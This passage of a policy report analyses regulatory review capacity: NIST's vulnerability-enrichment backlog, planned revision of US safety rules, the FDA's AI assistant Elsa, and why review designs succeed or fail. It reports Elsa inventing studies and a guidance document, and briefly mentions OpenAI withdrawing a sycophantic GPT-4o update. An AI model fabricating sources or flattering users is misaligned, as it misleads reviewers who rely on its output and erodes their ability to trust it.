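NIST's policy during this time was to put the most urgent flaws first, including those that attackers were already using, but it set no time limit for them. The inspectors chose one working day as a reasonable limit and checked 226 records. Analysts had missed the limit for 34 per cent of them. One day is strict, but federal agencies have only two weeks to repair these flaws.

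In 2025 NIST's analysts enriched nearly 42,000 records of software flaws, 45 per cent more than in any earlier year, and still fell behind. NIST (2026) therefore announced in April that it would enrich only records of flaws that met certain criteria, such as being in critical software. It labels the rest "lowest priority". NIST also shortened the queue by moving the old backlog, still not enriched, into a category called "Not Scheduled".

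The inspector general had projected that the number of new security flaws would pass 60,000 in 2026. It passed 100,000 by mid-November, according to *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000* (Abdullahi, 2026). The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the surge to AI. It also estimates that attackers exploit only about 1.4 per cent of flaws, according to *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (Clubic, November 2026).

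These figures strongly support sorting. If attackers exploited 1.4 per cent of 100,000 flaws, or 1,400, analysts who enriched 42,000 records at random would cover about 590 of them. With a rule that picked out 90 per cent of the exploited flaws, they would cover 1,260 and miss 140.

It is hard to find a good rule for deciding which security flaws to fix first. A severity score measures how much damage an attack could do, not how likely an attack is. Abdullahi argues that companies also need to know whether attackers are using a flaw and how exposed their own systems are.

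Severity scores also depend on who assigns them. When pairs of the inspector general's specialists rated 69 flaws, they gave identical ratings for only eight (12 per cent). This figure somewhat overstates the disagreement, because each score combines several ratings and a difference in any one counted as disagreement. NIST replied that its own analysts train for months and double-check every score.

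Evidence that attackers are already using a flaw is a better guide, but it comes only after somebody has been attacked. NIST admits that its criteria may miss dangerous flaws, and invites users to email if they think it has misclassified one. A random audit would be a poor check. In the example, only about 1 in 400 of the 58,000 unenriched records would be for a flaw that attackers exploit, so checking 500 would probably turn up one or two. NIST could learn more by checking how it had labelled each flaw that attackers later used.

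Duplicated work made the shortage worse. CISA started its own enrichment programme in May 2024, using the same contractor, and by the end of 2025 the two agencies had repeated each other's work at least 21,000 times. The government has since announced an AI-powered clearinghouse for software flaws. In *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026), experts said the promises made for it were overblown but that it could help organisations set priorities.

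### Planned revision in US safety regulation

Planned revision is meant to keep rules from becoming outdated by including in each rule, when it is made, a duty to gather evidence and revise the rule at set times. Every US president from Carter to Clinton told agencies to review their rules. In *Planned adaptation in risk regulation*, McCray, Oye and Petersen (2010) examined 32 reported initiatives, mostly in environmental, health and safety regulation. They found only five programmes in which officials had committed in advance to reconsidering a rule and also made a systematic effort to produce new evidence for the review.

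More than half of the 32 failed because agencies had not carried them out or had changed nothing substantial. Six were promises to review rules every two, three or five years, and McCray and colleagues could not confirm that anyone had kept them. Other agencies changed rules without studying their effects. Highway safety officials published a series of studies of past rules, but staff knew of no rule that had changed as a result.

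The five programmes that passed covered air-quality standards, aircraft safety, the monitoring of drugs after approval, and nutrition standards for people and for animals. The air-quality programme was the most developed. In 1977 Congress told the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to review its standards for six pollutants every five years. Congress later paid for a ten-year research programme on airborne particles, timed to inform the coming reviews. Early standards counted all suspended particles. As studies linked smaller particles more strongly to disease, the agency switched to counting only those under 10 micrometres across and later added a limit for those under 2.5.

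The EPA often missed the five-year schedule and began several reviews only after opponents sued. McCray and colleagues still regard the programme as a model because the standards did change, some becoming stricter and others looser.

Outsiders, usually Congress, had imposed the successful programmes on the agencies. These programmes separated the people who assessed the evidence from those who decided whether to change the rule. For example, Congress made the National Transportation Safety Board independent of the transport department in 1975, after a dispute over faulty cargo doors on DC-10 aircraft. A known review date also gave researchers and their funders a reason to study the question. Regular funding mattered too, since the nutrition reviews became irregular once it ended.

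Agencies had understandable reasons to resist reopening their rules. Some officials said they barely had the resources to write new rules, let alone revisit old ones. Companies find it harder to plan, and may put off complying, if a rule could soon change. An agency that reverses itself may also look weak.

The survey shows that planned revision is possible, but does not show how much it helps. McCray and colleagues searched informally, looked only at the United States, and judged programmes by their procedures. Two of the five programmes also had serious problems later. Accident investigation did not prevent the second 737 MAX crash, and many of the FDA's follow-up studies are now late.

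Fixed review dates may also suit pollution better than AI. The effect of particles on the lungs stays much the same while scientists study it, so evidence from one review is still useful at the next. An AI model may be off the market before its first review. Regulators required to revise the rules after a serious incident would respond sooner, as accident investigators do, although somebody would already have been harmed.

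### AI tools for reviewers

AI could increase review capacity without new staff. In June 2025 the FDA launched Elsa, an AI assistant for all its employees, and said the tool was already speeding up reviews of clinical trial plans.

Staff gave a more mixed account. CNN spoke to six current and former employees that July. Three found Elsa helpful for tasks such as writing meeting notes, according to Gizmodo's *FDA’s New Drug Approval AI Is Generating Fake Studies*. Three said it had invented studies or misrepresented real ones, according to Engadget's *FDA employees say the agency's Elsa generative AI hallucinates entire studies*. In NOTUS's *‘They Have To Figure Out If They Can Trust The Software’*, a reviewer said colleagues had searched the agency's network for a guidance document that Elsa had made up. These few interviews can't show how common such errors were. The health department told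 NOTUS that Elsa had "markedly improved efficiencies" and that staff received training and warnings about false output.

The early version of Elsa had no access to the FDA's files, which limited both its usefulness and the damage it could do. Elsa 4.0, released in May 2026, is linked to a platform that combines more than 40 of the agency's data systems. The FDA says experts check everything Elsa produces, but its announcement gives no figures for speed or accuracy. The health secretary told Congress that more than 90 per cent of FDA reviewers use AI tools, but that figure doesn't show whether the tools help. Another official reported an 85 per cent gain in efficiency, but only in answering freedom-of-information requests, according to Hogan Lovells' *FDA AI tool Elsa 4.0 and HALO unveiled* (2026).

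Proestel, Jeng and colleagues (2025), researchers from the FDA and IBM, measured accuracy on a narrower task in *Semantic Search of FDA Guidance Documents Using Generative AI*. They tested whether an IBM search tool combined with a language model could answer questions about FDA guidance, and three clinical experts scored the answers.

- **Fully correct:** 69.6 per cent.
- **Partly correct, with no false information:** 17.0 per cent.
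- **Wrong or irrelevant:** 13.4 per cent.

The tool cited the right document 89.2 per cent of the time. Of the 15 wrong or irrelevant answers, only one was clearly invented, while in eight the tool had found the wrong document or the wrong passage. Errors of this second kind may be harder to notice than an invented study, because the source exists and the reviewer has to read it to see that it doesn't answer the question.

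The study used models available in 2023. Current models are much more capable, so Elsa's error rate today is probably lower than the one the study found. The study also did not measure how much time the tool saved, which depends on how long it takes to check an answer compared with finding it. At the 2023 error rate, a reviewer who asked 20 questions and checked none of the answers could expect two or three bad ones.

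People who are short of time may rely on AI more. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images. They first worked alone, then repeated the task with AI advice at least two weeks later. In each round, they had limited time for half the images. The AI improved their estimates overall, but wrong advice led experts to change answers they had got right on their own, at a rate of about 7 per cent. This was no more frequent under time pressure, but the resulting errors were larger. More experienced experts relied on the AI less.

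Estimating cells in an image is very different from judging a drug application, and 28 people is a small sample. A much larger experiment, described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), supports part of the finding. Its 2,784 participants labelled data with AI help, and they were less likely to correct the AI's mistakes when doing so took extra effort or when they had a favourable view of AI.

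This is a particular concern at the FDA, which adopted Elsa as it was losing reviewers. Athni (2026), in *US Food and Drug Administration Shifts to AI-Enhanced Regulatory Review*, warns that further cuts could leave too few people to check its output, and that reviewers who rarely read the original evidence may lose the skill to judge it. It is also unclear who is in charge of the tools, because the commissioner and the chief AI officer have both left, according to Bilodeau (2026), in *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?*

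Other overseers are adopting similar tools. Graham (2026) reports in *VA watchdog uses AI to help compile healthcare facility audits* that inspectors at the Department of Veterans Affairs use a chatbot to go through interview transcripts and other inspection data. Any of these agencies could measure the effect of AI by letting staff use it on a random selection of files, then comparing the time taken and the errors a second reviewer finds with those for the remaining files.

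### Why the same design can succeed in one field and fail in another

Much depends on how quickly people can discover and reverse a mistake. The cost of a false approval is roughly:

Cost = cost per day × (days to notice + days to stop) + damage that nobody can undo

OpenAI withdrew its sycophantic GPT-4o update within days, whereas Makena, a drug for preventing premature birth, stayed on sale for about 12 years. Both releases were staged in some sense, but they differed in how soon evidence arrived and who could act on it. With the 737 MAX, nearly all the harm came from the crashes themselves, so quick withdrawal would have helped only after the first one.

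Institutions notice harm sooner when it is easier to see. Monitoring revealed the COVID-19 vaccines' rare side effects within months. A drug that fails to prolong life produces no such signal, because its patients were already seriously ill. Harm from delay is usually even harder to see, so the FCC probably faced less pressure to act quickly on cellular phones than it would have if the wait had injured people.

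How quickly an institution can stop something depends on who has the power to act. An exchange's computers can halt trading in seconds. Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors had legal powers but spent months seeking agreement among themselves. Britain's AI Security Institute can find a dangerous fault but can't order a company to fix it. Better tests would help little in either case. Anthropic had the power to act on its promise to pause, but it could also cancel the promise.

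More staff and time help most when reviewers have too many files of a familiar kind. They would have done less in the 737 MAX review, because Boeing's documents left out the stronger version of MCAS. But extra hours helped patent examiners most with obviousness, which takes judgement as well as searching, so a shortage of time can also make unfamiliar products harder to understand.

Review deadlines are least risky for products that a regulator can withdraw quickly and whose faults soon become apparent. A telephone company, for example, can drop a bad calling feature in a day. For an aircraft or a downloadable AI model, missing a deadline usually does less harm than rushing an approval.

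### Limits of the comparison

Most of these cases are well known because something went badly wrong or unusually well. Long inquiries are rarely written about banks whose supervisors acted in time, or about payment services that started under a letter of no objection and closed with little notice. As a result, delegated review looks worse here than it would in a random sample of aircraft, and permissive treatment of new payment services may look better. Most of the cases are also American, and courts, legislatures and company lawyers have more influence over regulators in the United States than in many other countries.

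Researchers judged drug reviews by later safety warnings, patents by the decisions of foreign offices, sandboxes by how much money firms raised, and telephone rules by what customers would have paid. There is no sound way to convert these measures into a single score. A design can also look successful because researchers measured only what it was good at, as with sandboxes, whose effect on consumers remains unknown.

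The evidence ratings partly reflect how well each field keeps records. Patent offices publish millions of decisions, and their examiners' promotions created a natural experiment. AI companies have made far fewer release decisions and disclose little about them. Automatic stops or safety cases might work well for AI, but so far there is no comparable way to test them.

Institutions also tend to adopt several designs at once, which makes their effects hard to separate. The 1992 drug law brought both deadlines and new staff, and the authorities that approved COVID-19 vaccines had public money and unusually close monitoring as well as rolling review. Regulators could make future comparisons easier by introducing a new design in randomly chosen offices a year before the others. The remaining offices would still be a useful comparison group if the technology changed during that year, because it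 would change for both groups.
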